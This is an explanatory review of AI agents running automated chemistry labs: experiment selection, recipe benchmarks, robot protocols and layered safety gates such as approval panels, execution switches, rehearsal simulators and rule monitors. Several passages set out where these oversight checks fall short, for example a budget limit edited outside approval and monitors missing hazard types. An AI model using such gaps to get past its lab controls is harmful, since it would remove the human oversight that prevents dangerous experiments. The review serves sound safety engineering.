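Physical campaigns are too slow and expensive to repeat under every arrangement, so most direct comparisons come from benchmarks. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the work on the same set of problems.

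| Who chooses the trials | Score |
|---|---|
| An agent first, then an optimiser called TuRBO | 0.570 |
| An agent throughout | 0.569 |
| An agent first, then a standard Bayesian optimiser | 0.524 |
| An optimiser that a language model wrote | 0.501 |
| A standard Bayesian optimiser throughout | 0.451 |

The agent's benefit apparently came from choosing the early experiments. TuRBO could then take over with no loss, whereas handing over to the standard optimiser lost much of the gain. A-Lab GPSS also used agents first and an optimiser later, but the agent still made the final choice. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) proposes combining the two more closely, with the agent staying at the centre of the loop and delegating the statistical modelling to a Bayesian optimiser.

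Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, tested five models on a ten-variable hydrogen-production problem and a simulated game of pétanque. Combining a language model with an optimiser worked better than using the optimiser alone. Without an optimiser, the language models did best when they chose one experiment at a time, so they may do less well in laboratories whose equipment requires batches, as the furnaces at Berkeley do.

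The most serious objection to letting an agent choose experiments is that it may not be learning from them. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave agents either the true results of their experiments or the same results in shuffled order. The agents performed equally well either way, which suggests they were relying on what they already knew. Classical methods consistently beat the agents. The models were open-source and the tasks involved genes and molecular properties, so the finding may not carry over to stronger models in a materials laboratory. SynAgent changed direction after its film at 700 °C, so there is at least one clear case of a result altering an agent's plans.

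The evidence for A-Lab GPSS is less direct. Fei and colleagues sorted the factual claims in the agents' justifications and found that about a fifth drew on outside knowledge. That share fell as the campaign went on, so the agents were evidently citing the data more, but this doesn't show that the data changed their choices. Shuffling the experimental record before asking for proposals would test that without any furnace runs.

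In one physical trial at the University of Liverpool, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues gave a language model and chemists 160 experiments each to find a better catalyst in a search with 25 variables (*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*). Möller and colleagues report that the model needed about one hour of reasoning, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists, and ran its experiments at twice the rate. But it concentrated on a narrow set of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists tried more varied mixtures, and their best catalyst was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model.

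## From a written plan to a physical experiment and back

Whether a chemist, an optimiser or an agent chooses the next experiment, the choice starts as words and numbers. Software has to rewrite it several times before a machine can act on it, and the result has to be converted back through similar steps. For example, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a Toronto campaign to find the best oxidant for turning p-toluidine into an organic dye. A well held 0.1 mL of 20 mM p-toluidine, or 2 µmol, and up to four equivalents of oxidant. One equivalent is one molecule of reagent per molecule of starting material, so four equivalents are 8 µmol.

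The table shows how a pipetting robot might prepare such a well. The oxidant stock concentration of 80 mM is illustrative and does not come from the Toronto campaign.

| Form of the instruction | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the oxidant and amount that give the most dye |
| Recipe | 2 µmol of p-toluidine, 4 equivalents of oxidant, water to make up 0.2 mL |
| Machine-readable protocol | Transfer 100 µL from the oxidant stock to well D4 |
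| Scheduled task | Step 31 of this run, to start when the robot is free |
| Driver command | Dispense, with a volume and a position |
| Physical action | A plunger moves and liquid leaves the tip |

### From a candidate to a recipe

Finding a recipe for this dye is fairly easy because chemists already know the reaction. It is much harder for a material that nobody has made. Software can calculate a crystal's properties from the arrangement of its atoms, but the calculation does not show how to make the crystal.

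Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* measures this gap. The company, a San Francisco start-up (Evertiq, *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round*, 2026), builds agents that search for new chip materials. It released the benchmark in August 2026 together with its funding announcement (yam News, *Discovered Materials完成900萬美元種子輪融資，加速半導體晶片新材料的應用*, 2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in the problem the benchmark describes.

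Seven language models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers could use to cool stacked layers of memory and logic. A candidate counted as a discovery if calculations showed a stable crystal with a thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K), a dielectric constant below 10 and enough stiffness. The model also had to write a recipe for making the material. A language model marked each recipe using criteria written by experts in thin-film deposition, who reviewed and calibrated its marking. A recipe was called a "plausible synthesis route" if it received the best of three verdicts, which meant that a reviewer would attempt it.

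The models found more than 500 candidates, and one had a plausible route.

| Model | Would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to succeed | Would attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for Fable 5 and Opus 5 add up to slightly more than the 160 and 222 submissions the company lists, but the difference is too small to matter. About 91% of the recipes in the table received the worst verdict, most often because they had no reasonable way of forming the intended crystal. The company was still trying to make the one material with a plausible route when it published these results, so the verdict on that material is also a prediction.

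The number of candidates also depends on how well software recognises duplicates. In one earlier run, Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, describing the crystal with larger and larger repeating blocks. The novelty check compared only the blocks, so the same crystal could pass as new.

A language model used as the marker may also rely more on simple rules than on chemistry. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, tested this kind of judgement against 240 real syntheses, in which they fired eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol two recipes for the same oxide and asked which would give the purer product. It chose correctly 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Hiding the names of the target and ingredients lowered its accuracy only to 68%, whereas hiding the temperatures lowered it by about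 14 percentage points. The model mostly applied a rule that hotter is better, which suited most of these oxides. The model did use chemistry for one oxide that formed only at low temperature, where hiding the names lowered its accuracy from 62% to 25%.

The result applies only loosely to Material Discovery Bench because these were powders with fixed ingredients and the model had no expert criteria. It still shows that a model can grade recipes fairly well without understanding much of the chemistry, and that its grades are then least reliable for unusual materials.

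Chemists also struggle with new materials. Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, carried out recipes written by a chemist and by a language model for a family of layered oxides. In the first round, 83% of attempts at known compounds succeeded with the chemist's recipes and 75% with the model's. For unreported compounds, 17% succeeded with the chemist's recipes and 22% with the model's. Success depended far more on whether the compound was new than on who had written the recipe. The success rates for unreported compounds are generous, because an attempt counted as a success if it gave any new phase, intended or not.

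### From a recipe to a protocol

A recipe often leaves choices open, so whoever carries it out has to finish the design. In Bassen and colleagues' study, the language model's recipes gave temperature ranges and alternative methods. One recipe, for Ba₂CeO₄, offered two routes, and the laboratory tried both but only one worked. If the record omits the route used in each attempt, the same recipe appears to have both succeeded and failed.

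The chemist's recipes had gaps too. One called for growing crystals from molten salt in a platinum crucible. The barium carbonate in the mixture reacted with the crucible and formed Ba₃PtO₅, a compound with a previously unknown type of structure. Because the crucible counted as equipment, a database that listed only the ingredients would not have shown where the product's platinum came from.

Someone must settle all these choices before a robot can run the experiment. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks turning an experiment into steps for a robot called Big Kahuna, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* (2026). AutoLabs, a group of agents built on an OpenAI model, now does this translation quickly. But the slow method gave two people with different knowledge a chance to notice when they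 had misunderstood each other.

#### The Chemputer and XDL

Chemical programming languages make a procedure explicit enough for a machine to follow. Chemists use one such language, XDL (the chemical description language), to write procedures for the Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow. An XDL file lists steps such as adding, heating and stirring, each with its settings, but does not specify pumps or valves. Each platform translates the steps into commands for its own hardware, so the same file can run on different machines.

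*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) explains how this works on the Chemputer. The Chempiler program takes the XDL file and a graph of how the platform's parts are connected, and generates low-level code for that particular machine. The graph is a weak point because it describes the laboratory as it was when someone last updated it. If someone has since swapped two bottles, the Chempiler will generate code that matches the graph but draws from the wrong bottle.

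Hardware also limits portability. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (Gahler, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost any platform can add, heat and stir, but that separation, evaporation and chromatography need the right hardware. A valid XDL file can therefore include a step that the local machine cannot perform.

The same paper adds conditions to XDL. A "Measure" step compares a sensor reading with a set value and stores the result as true or false, and this result determines which later steps run. For instance, a procedure could stop a reaction if the mixture has turned red and otherwise transfer it to another vessel. This addition makes XDL Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation. To demonstrate this, the researchers used coloured liquids in vials as the memory of a simple computer, which added 5 and 3.

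The demonstration concerns the logic a procedure can contain, not its chemistry. A program in such a language may never finish, which is a familiar problem in computing. For example, a loop that waits for a mixture to turn red needs a time limit in case the mixture never does.

Language models can translate ordinary written procedures into these formal languages, but the translation can hide guesses. If a published method says "stir overnight", the protocol needs a number of hours. The model might supply 16, and a reader couldn't tell that the chemist hadn't chosen that figure. The translation should therefore mark any values the model filled in.

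### Scheduled tasks and reviewed drivers

Once a protocol is finished, orchestration software schedules each task and prevents two users from controlling the same device at once. For the chromatograph in Toronto, a service beside the instrument keeps a first-come, first-served queue and reserves the instrument before each run.

Waiting for an instrument can change an experiment. Over one period of 8 hours 27 minutes, the Toronto agent submitted 13 wells to the instrument one after another. Unless someone stops the reactions first, wells that wait longer also react for longer. A recipe that specifies a one-hour reaction does not account for the queue, so the record needs to include the actual times.

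When the task's turn comes, a driver turns the named command into the movements of one device. Ren, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PUDA*, describe a system from Singapore that uses the driver as the boundary between agent and machine. Agents compose protocols, and reviewed drivers control the hardware. In practice, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists the available machines and reads which commands each driver offers.
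2. It writes a protocol as a structured text file that names commands and gives their settings.
3. PUDA checks that each command exists and that its inputs are present, of the right type and within the allowed range.
4. A messaging system carries each command to a small program beside the instrument, which calls the driver.
5. The driver performs the action and returns a status, any error and any data.

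While an experiment is running, the agent can ask a robot to dispense 100 µL but cannot change how the robot does it. Each command does one thing, so the log shows which step failed. Between experiments, a coding agent may help improve a driver, and other agents can use the new version once it has passed review and the service has restarted.

This arrangement leaves engineers with little code to review, however many protocols the agents write. It also limits the agents to actions for which a driver exists. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not calibrate instruments, certify that the chemistry is safe, or guarantee that every possible command is safe. They describe a design and mention several laboratories that use it, but give no error rates.

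### A valid command for the wrong experiment

A wrong concentration can pass through all of this. Suppose that someone prepares the illustrative 80 mM stock and the software records it as 0.8 M, ten times too strong. The software then calculates the volume for four equivalents:

8 µmol ÷ 0.8 µmol per µL = 10 µL

But each microlitre really contains 0.08 µmol, so the well receives:

10 µL × 0.08 µmol per µL = 0.8 µmol, or 0.4 equivalents

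The command is valid, but it produces the wrong experiment. Dispensing 10 µL is an ordinary request, and the robot does it accurately. The protocol also adds 90 µL of water to reach 0.2 mL, so the well looks as full as it should. Weighing the dispensed liquid, one of the feedback loops Ren and colleagues suggest, would only confirm that the robot had dispensed 10 µL.

The same error affects every well that uses the stock. The Toronto screen tested each oxidant at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents, but with this error the wells would contain 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The yields might still rise smoothly with the amount of oxidant, which would make the data look trustworthy. The oxidant would appear less effective than the others, and a closed loop might drop it. A robot might happen to reject the smallest dose, 1.25 µL, if its minimum volume is higher. To find the error reliably, someone has to compare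 the recorded concentration with independent evidence, such as the weight of solid that went into the bottle.

### Building the missing drivers and skills

PUDA relies on drivers that already exist. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents running on GPT-6 Astra built what a laboratory lacked for a given experiment.

The process starts with a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory used to rehearse the robot's tasks. The user supplies photographs of the devices, their network addresses and, where available, their model numbers. The agent looks for existing 3D models of the equipment. If it finds none, it builds approximate ones from manufacturers' documents and the photographs, and adds moving parts such as doors and drawers. It then compares pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist with the same views in the digital twin, and shifts the simulated equipment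 until the views match.

Each simulated device accepts the same commands as the real one, at a different address. A program that works in simulation can therefore run in the laboratory without another translation, which removes one possible source of errors. The drawback is that only the address determines whether a program runs a simulation or a real experiment.

The agents also write missing device interfaces, such as one that streams joint positions to a robot arm, and develop robot skills. One of the hardest skills was opening the sample drawer of a chromatograph designed for human hands. The first plan was to pull the drawer with magnets that the researchers had attached to it, but in real trials the magnets came loose before the drawer was fully open. The agent went back to the twin and found another method, hooking one finger of the gripper behind the front panel. The robot then had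 to fit the plate into a holder with only about 0.2 mm to spare on each side in one direction. The model of the room was not accurate enough for this, so the robot relied on cameras and force sensors for the last part of the movement.

When a method works repeatedly, the agent saves it as a script with fixed actions, sensor conditions and recovery steps. The script then runs without the language model, which was too slow to reason through every movement during a chemical experiment. The model takes over again only if something happens that the script does not cover.

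Bai and colleagues' system gives agents more freedom than PUDA does to write the code that moves machines. The team relied on repeated physical tests under human supervision, and the user had to approve trials on real equipment. If a saved script fails during a run, the agent can step back in, whereas an agent using PUDA can then choose only among reviewed commands.

#### The quantum-dot experiment

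The main test was a synthesis of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles that glow under ultraviolet light. The screen combined four ratios of a stabilising molecule to cadmium, three ratios of thiourea (the sulfur source) to cadmium, and four pH values, giving 48 conditions with two wells each on a 96-well plate.

People made the stock solutions and pipetted them into the source plate. The operator told the system which stocks, plates and pipette tips were available and where they were. The system designed the screen, wrote the pipetting program and ran it in a simulator. The operator approved the plan before execution, and people could stop the workflow at any time. The approved program carried a digital fingerprint, and the gateway to the robot was set to reject any altered version.

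The pipetting robot then executed 236 commands. A robot arm took the plate through 19 stages, including sealing it, setting it down to regrip it and loading it into an optical reader. The reader held the plate at 60 °C and measured it for eight hours. The strongest glow at 560 nm came from well H8, which had a pH of 10 and 1.5 molecules each of stabiliser and thiourea per cadmium ion.

The experiment shows that agents can connect liquid handling, a robot arm and a measurement into one working procedure. It is weaker evidence about quantum dots. The best wells were at the highest pH tested and were still getting brighter at the end, so the best conditions may lie outside the screen. The pH also rose from the top rows of the plate to the bottom ones, so uneven heating could have contributed to the difference in brightness. The experiment was also a single pass through the cycle, with no second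 screen based on the first.

The stock solutions are also where the earlier concentration error could have entered. Before the run, the system checked that it had enough water, a useful test because each row needed 1,380 of the 1,500 µL available. But it relied on the operator's figure of 10 mM for the cadmium stock, and a simulator that uses the same figure as the protocol cannot detect an error in it.

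### From the sample back to the database

A driver's reply that a command has finished does not prove that the intended physical action happened. Bai and colleagues found that some device failures produced no error message, so the agent could not tell success from failure. Small differences between the requested and actual results are normal even when everything works. On a second platform, which pumps reaction mixtures through tubing, a request for 650 µL produced a slug of liquid that sensors measured at 638 to 642 µL.

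On the way back from experiment to plan, each result must first stay linked to the right sample. An instrument records the position it measured, and only the laboratory's records connect that position with a recipe. Before the Toronto system queues a measurement, it confirms that the sample exists in the database and creates an entry for the result. These steps give the result file a place in the database, but they cannot confirm what is in the well. If a robot loaded the quantum-dot plate back to front, the system would file the signal from H8 under A5, and the best result would appear to come from pH 8.5 instead of pH 10. All 96 wells were full, so no unexpected blank would reveal the mistake.

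The raw file is more useful with a note of what happened while the instrument was recording it. Bai and colleagues used a tubing platform to run a short series of light-driven reactions, and scored each one by the ratio of two areas in its spectrum. The seven runs in the main comparison scored between 0.30 and 0.36. A later run used the same settings as the best of them and scored 0.31, but its slug of liquid had broken up on the way. They left this run out of the comparison. Without the note about the broken slug, a reader of the database would see a failed attempt to reproduce the best result.

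Processing then reduces the file to a number, and qualifications such as the number's uncertainty can be lost. In Toronto, the best wells of three oxidant systems gave between 6.8% and 8.2% as much product signal as the best well overall. The relative uncertainty was about 13%, so *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* does not rank the three. Software that received only the percentages might rank them anyway. In the weakest wells, an impurity overlapped with the product, so the agent correctly reported the values as upper limits. A database field that accepts only a number would record "at most 1%" as "1%".

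Results return to the agent through the database record. In Toronto, a background program watches for finished measurements, copies the files to the agent's workspace, updates the campaign's ledger and starts the agent's next turn. The agent rereads the saved records each turn instead of relying on its earlier conversation. The loop can therefore continue after a restart, but the agent cannot consider anything missing from the records. The campaign's count, for example, covers 20 of the 32 injections, because the others took place before approval or during method development.

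PUDA links its records with a run number that appears on every command, reply and measurement. It can also calculate a fingerprint of the whole project, which changes if anyone later alters a record. The fingerprint cannot reveal an entry that was wrong from the start, such as a stock solution incorrectly recorded as 0.8 M.

A correction has to be applied to everything that depends on the original value. At A-Lab GPSS, correcting a conductivity value did not update the notes the agent had already written about it. Similarly, correcting the oxidant stock from 0.8 M to 80 mM in the inventory would leave the well labelled "4 equivalents". The mistake would not be visible from the label alone, but if the record also includes the 10 µL the robot dispensed and the bottle it came from, anyone can work out that the well received 0.4 equivalents.

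## Checks that run before an instruction reaches an instrument

The checks missed the wrong concentration recorded for the oxidant stock because they covered only the command, not the contents of the bottle. Software can test four separate things about a request before a machine acts on it, and a request can pass three tests and fail the fourth.

| What the check tests | A request that fails only this test |
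|---|---|
| Is the request well formed? | An injection of "0.2" from well C3, with no unit |
| Is it authorised? | A complete request for well H8, which nobody approved for this campaign |
| Can the equipment do it now? | An approved injection while someone else is using the chromatograph |
| Is the chemistry safe and sensible? | Pouring hydrochloric acid into a beaker of bleach, which releases chlorine gas |

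The first three checks are operational and use information that the laboratory's software already holds, such as lists of commands, permissions and the state of each device. The fourth is chemical and requires knowledge of how substances behave when mixed. A safe instruction can still give misleading results, for example if it under-doses a well.

### One approval for a whole campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the November 2026 study from Toronto, describes operational checks on a real LC-MS instrument and reports how often each one rejected a request.

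A researcher tells the agent the campaign's purpose, and the agent drafts the campaign limits: the objective, the measure for ranking wells, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it may use. Software checks whether the instrument accepts the method, and an approval panel appears in the project's chat room. If the researcher declines, the plan remains a draft and nothing joins the instrument's queue. Once the researcher approves, the agent can choose, submit and repeat measurements without asking again.

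There is also an execution switch, separate from the approval. While it is off, the agent can fill in the form for a single injection, but a person has to submit it. The researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything in the laboratory.

Each request then goes through several programs:

1. The agent process, on the laboratory's server, tests the request's arguments, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the instrument method.
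2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project.
3. The device service, on the instrument's own computer, tests the method against a list of approved ones, and checks that the queue has room and the instrument is free and ready.

Two programs on separate computers therefore check the method, so a fault in the agent process alone would not let an unapproved method run. The injection budget and the list of permitted wells are less protected, because in the published description only the agent process checks them.

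### The oxidant screen and its refusals

The agent proposed the screen using reagents the laboratory had, and experimental chemists reviewed it. The screen compared six oxidant systems in four amounts each, with four control wells, for a total of 28 wells. People pipetted the plate by hand, let the reactions run for 16 hours, stopped them with sodium thiosulfate and loaded the plate into the instrument.

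The agent obtained usable data from 26 wells and flagged the other two, B2 and C4, as probable failed transfers. The best well was E4, which used four equivalents of potassium permanganate and gave about 30% of the theoretical yield. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a reference sample made afterwards confirmed it.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main chat room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

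| Reason for refusal | Count | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session held the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The queue was full | 1 | Device service |

Refusals were more common than 12 in 465 suggests, because few of those calls tried to run the instrument. Ten of the refusals concerned injections, and 31 of the agent's injections went ahead, or about one refusal for every three successful requests. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The agent later worked for more than eight hours without a refusal or a message from the researcher.

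Eight of the 12 refusals stopped the agent from repeating something it had already done, and three occurred because an instrument was busy or a queue was full. Only one concerned permission. The execution switch was off, so the agent posted its request in the chat room and waited for the researcher to enable execution. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign did not test whether the checks would enforce those two limits.

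The device service refused one more instruction after the researchers had exported the log. The researcher had asked for B2 and C4 again, and the agent resubmitted B2 while someone was running the instrument directly from the manufacturer's software. The service detected this because it checks the instrument as well as its own queue.

No check could have caught a wrong stock concentration here either. Two of the six oxidant systems, eight wells in all, used sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. It loses strength in storage, and nobody measured its concentration independently.

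In the permanganate wells, the product signals with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equivalents were 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best. The manufacturer's software showed the same unexplained dip at 2 equivalents, so the agent's processing did not cause it. The dip could be real chemistry or a pipetting error. Each condition had only one well, so the obvious next step is to repeat the reaction.

### A budget change outside the approval step

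About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a second approval.

This did no harm, because the researcher wanted the change and the campaign used 20 injections, which the original limit would have allowed. But the budget check compares each request with the number in the record, regardless of who entered it. If that number can change outside the approval step, the check no longer guarantees that a person approved the limit. An amendment panel like the original approval panel would fix this, provided the record also rejected direct edits.

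Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in physical operation. It is designed to block new submissions and keep new results from restarting the agent until a person releases the stop. It does not interrupt an injection already under way. A seven-minute chromatography run is best left to finish, but this stop would not be enough for an overheating reaction, which would remain dangerous after the agent stopped.

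### How the budget affected the search

The researcher had asked for every well, so the physical campaign could not test whether the agent chooses wells sensibly. The Toronto team tested this afterwards on the archived data. The same agent, running on Claude Opus 5, sent its requests through the same checks to a simulated instrument, which returned a well's file only when the agent selected that well. A campaign succeeded if the agent named E4 as the best well.

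| Injection budget | Successful campaigns | Chance that a random selection includes E4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically first measured E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with injection 14.5 on average for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets from 8 to 24.

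With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and did not reach E4 until its 21st injection. This happened in a single campaign, so it may not be typical. If it is, the budget that a person approves as a limit on spending also changes how the agent searches. The researchers recommend setting the budget deliberately and telling the agent whether to find the best well quickly or to cover the plate.

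Random order is a weak standard of comparison. The agent had instructions to measure the control well, which contained no oxidant. A fixed schedule could measure that well first and then the wells with the largest amount of each of the six oxidants, which would reach E4 by the seventh injection at the latest. This schedule benefits from hindsight, since the best well contained the largest amount, but it is also an obvious place to start. The study did not compare the agent with a fixed schedule or a Bayesian optimiser. It used one plate and one model, with at most three campaigns per budget. The results show that the agent can search this plate competently, but not that it searches better than simpler software would.

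### Rehearsing commands before they run

A pipetting robot has many more ways to damage itself than a chromatograph that samples finished wells, because it can hit a container, draw air from an empty well or pour into a full one. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that rehearses each block of commands before the robot runs it.

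VERID keeps a digital twin of the robot's work surface, with the position of every plate and the calculated volume in every well. When an agent proposes commands, the software runs them on a copy of the twin's current state. It rejects commands that would cause a collision, overfill a well, draw from an empty one, use up the pipette tips or pipette into a plate with its lid on. It tests the commands again when the agent sends them to the robot, in case something has changed since the rehearsal.

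The researchers tested VERID on a real Hamilton pipetting robot, using food dyes and water. In one experiment, the agent planned to mix the dye in a trough by lowering eight tips into it at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips, and the robot carried out the new plan.

That plan was physically possible but gave misleading measurements. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips. The film later washed into the test wells and added 4.9 µL to an intended 12 µL, an error of about 41%. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so it looked like the faulty one. To find the cause, the agent repeated the mixing with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, and the apparent shortfall moved to the first tip.

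The simulator missed this because its volume calculations did not include liquid clinging to the inside of a tip. A longer trough might have made the error harder to notice, because all eight tips would have carried extra dye and comparing them would have revealed nothing unusual.

An earlier experiment went wrong in a similar way. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of each dye at every step of a dilution series. The robot pipetted at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and for three of the four dyes each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Because such errors compound, ten steps at a factor of 1.45 would dilute a dye only about 41 times, instead of 1,024. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched video of the wells from the side and saw that dye had settled and that the tips were pressed against the bottom, so liquid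 could not flow freely. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, the factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

VERID's rehearsal therefore catches movements that the physical robot cannot make, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot delivers the right amount of liquid. Delley and colleagues also describe rules that reject hazardous combinations of reagents, but experiments with food dye and water could not test them.

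### A gate for a robot arm

In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a three-part gate on a robot arm that poured liquids and adjusted the acidity and electrical conductivity of solutions. Before each action, software checks whether the agent's call is well formed, whether it fits the experiment's progress, and whether the arm and sensors can physically carry it out. For example, the gate stops the arm from reaching for the pH meter while it still holds a test tube. If the gate refuses a call, nothing moves, and the agent receives an explanation and plans again.

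LabEvolver also saves lessons from completed trials, including the reasons for refusals, and gives them to the agent in later trials. The next table shows how often the gate refused an action while the agent brought a solution to pH 5.

| Language model | Refusals without saved lessons | Refusals with saved lessons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 |

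The arm reached the target in all six cases. Most of the improvement came from Qwen, which started with the most refusals. The 60% reduction in refusals reported in the abstract is relative to a simpler kind of agent, and amounts to a fall from five refusals to two across the three models.

These counts show that the agents learned to propose fewer forbidden actions. They do not measure the gate's safety, because a harmful action it let through would not be counted as a refusal. Finding such actions would take an independent review of everything the arm did. All three tests are operational and apply rules that people wrote. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not suit unfamiliar operations or new kinds of failure.

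### Turning safety rules into software

*Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a "syntax-to-safety gap" between commands that are valid and commands that are physically safe to execute. It proposes to close the gap by writing each of a laboratory's safety limits as a condition *c(x)* ≤ 0, where *x* is a list of numbers describing the laboratory's state, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks. For a flask that must not exceed 100 °C, *c(x)* is its temperature in °C minus 100.

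A limit of this kind identifies a dangerous state but does not keep the flask out of it. For that, *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the safety margin may shrink. The margin here is *h* = 100 − *T*, and the rule is:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how cautious the system is. Suppose that only the heater changes the temperature, *γ* is 0.1 per minute and the flask is at 90 °C. The margin is 10 °C, so the heater may warm the flask by at most 1 °C per minute. If an agent requests 3 °C per minute, the software chooses the permitted rate closest to the request, which is 1 °C per minute. At 99 °C, the maximum rate falls to 0.1 °C per minute.

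This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the flask, including the heat the reaction gives off. If the rule limits warming to 1 °C per minute and the reaction alone warms the flask by 2 °C per minute, the heater would have to switch off and something would have to cool the flask. Software that doesn't account for the reaction would still let the heater add 1 °C per minute, and the flask would warm by 3 °C per minute.

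*Safe-SDL* also treats each physical operation like a database transaction. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, tests it against the limits, carries it out and confirms the result. A failure at any stage aborts the transaction. The stages before execution matter most because a robot, unlike a database, cannot always undo a half-finished transaction, for example once it has mixed two liquids.

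*Safe-SDL* proposes a design framework and does not report a laboratory campaign. It supports the framework with analyses of two existing systems, UniLabOS and Osprey, and with language models' poor results on a test of laboratory safety. Those test results are a reason to build such gates, but they do not measure how well the gates work.

Someone also has to supply the limits. Most laboratories already have safety rules, but these are written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into monitors, small programs that test each action before a robot takes it. Given a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the model identifies the two substances, the actions the rule covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the forbidden condition and the response. The resulting monitor blocks a pour of either substance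 if the receiving container already holds the other. This is a chemical check, but it relies on a correct record of what each container holds.

Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard only in simulation. Their main result is that training the language model that produced the monitors reduced the rate of unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. With a simple program that searched the rules for set patterns, the rate was 34.2%, about 10 percentage points higher than with LabGuard.

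A second test used 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 7 of 70 | 1 |
| Pattern search | 34 of 70 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 of 70 | 7 |
| Correct translations from human annotators | 54 of 70 | 4 |

The trained model's monitors missed 29 scenarios. Better translation could have caught 13 of them. The other 16 involved hazards for which LabGuard has no type of monitor, such as a reaction that produces heat, so even perfect translations missed them.

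During ordinary simulated tasks, the monitors intervened at most 0.5% of the time and did not reduce the robot's success. However, LabGuard's own software counted the violations in those tasks, so the count excludes any hazard the software did not recognise. In a separate pouring test with an independent judge, LabGuard raised the success rate from 10% to 40% and cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. Most of this gain came from the part that restricts the robot's movements, so the test is better evidence about mechanical safety than about chemical safety.

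### Checking the chemistry itself

The Toronto researchers describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. This left a fairly small safety gap in the oxidant screen, because chemists had reviewed the design, people had mixed the reagents, and the agent could only inject samples from reactions that had already stopped. The gap will grow in the team's planned next step, when the agent will choose new conditions for a person or machine to prepare.

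*ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early chemical check, a tool that searches for a substance's registry number in international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. If it finds a match, the agent stops immediately. A second tool summarises a substance's hazards from the PubChem database. A list gives a clear answer for the substances on it, but it covers one substance at a time, so checking it can miss the danger of combining ordinary laboratory supplies such as hydrochloric acid and bleach. A newly invented compound may not have a registry number to search for.

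A language model can consider the whole procedure, including combinations, but its judgement may be wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduced LabSafety Bench, which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios and is also used in *Safe-SDL*. The paper found that the models of the time were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work, and warned that researchers might trust unsafe answers because the models seemed to understand the subject. Newer models may well do better. A laboratory using one as its chemical check would need to know how often that model misses a real hazard and how often it stops a harmless experiment.

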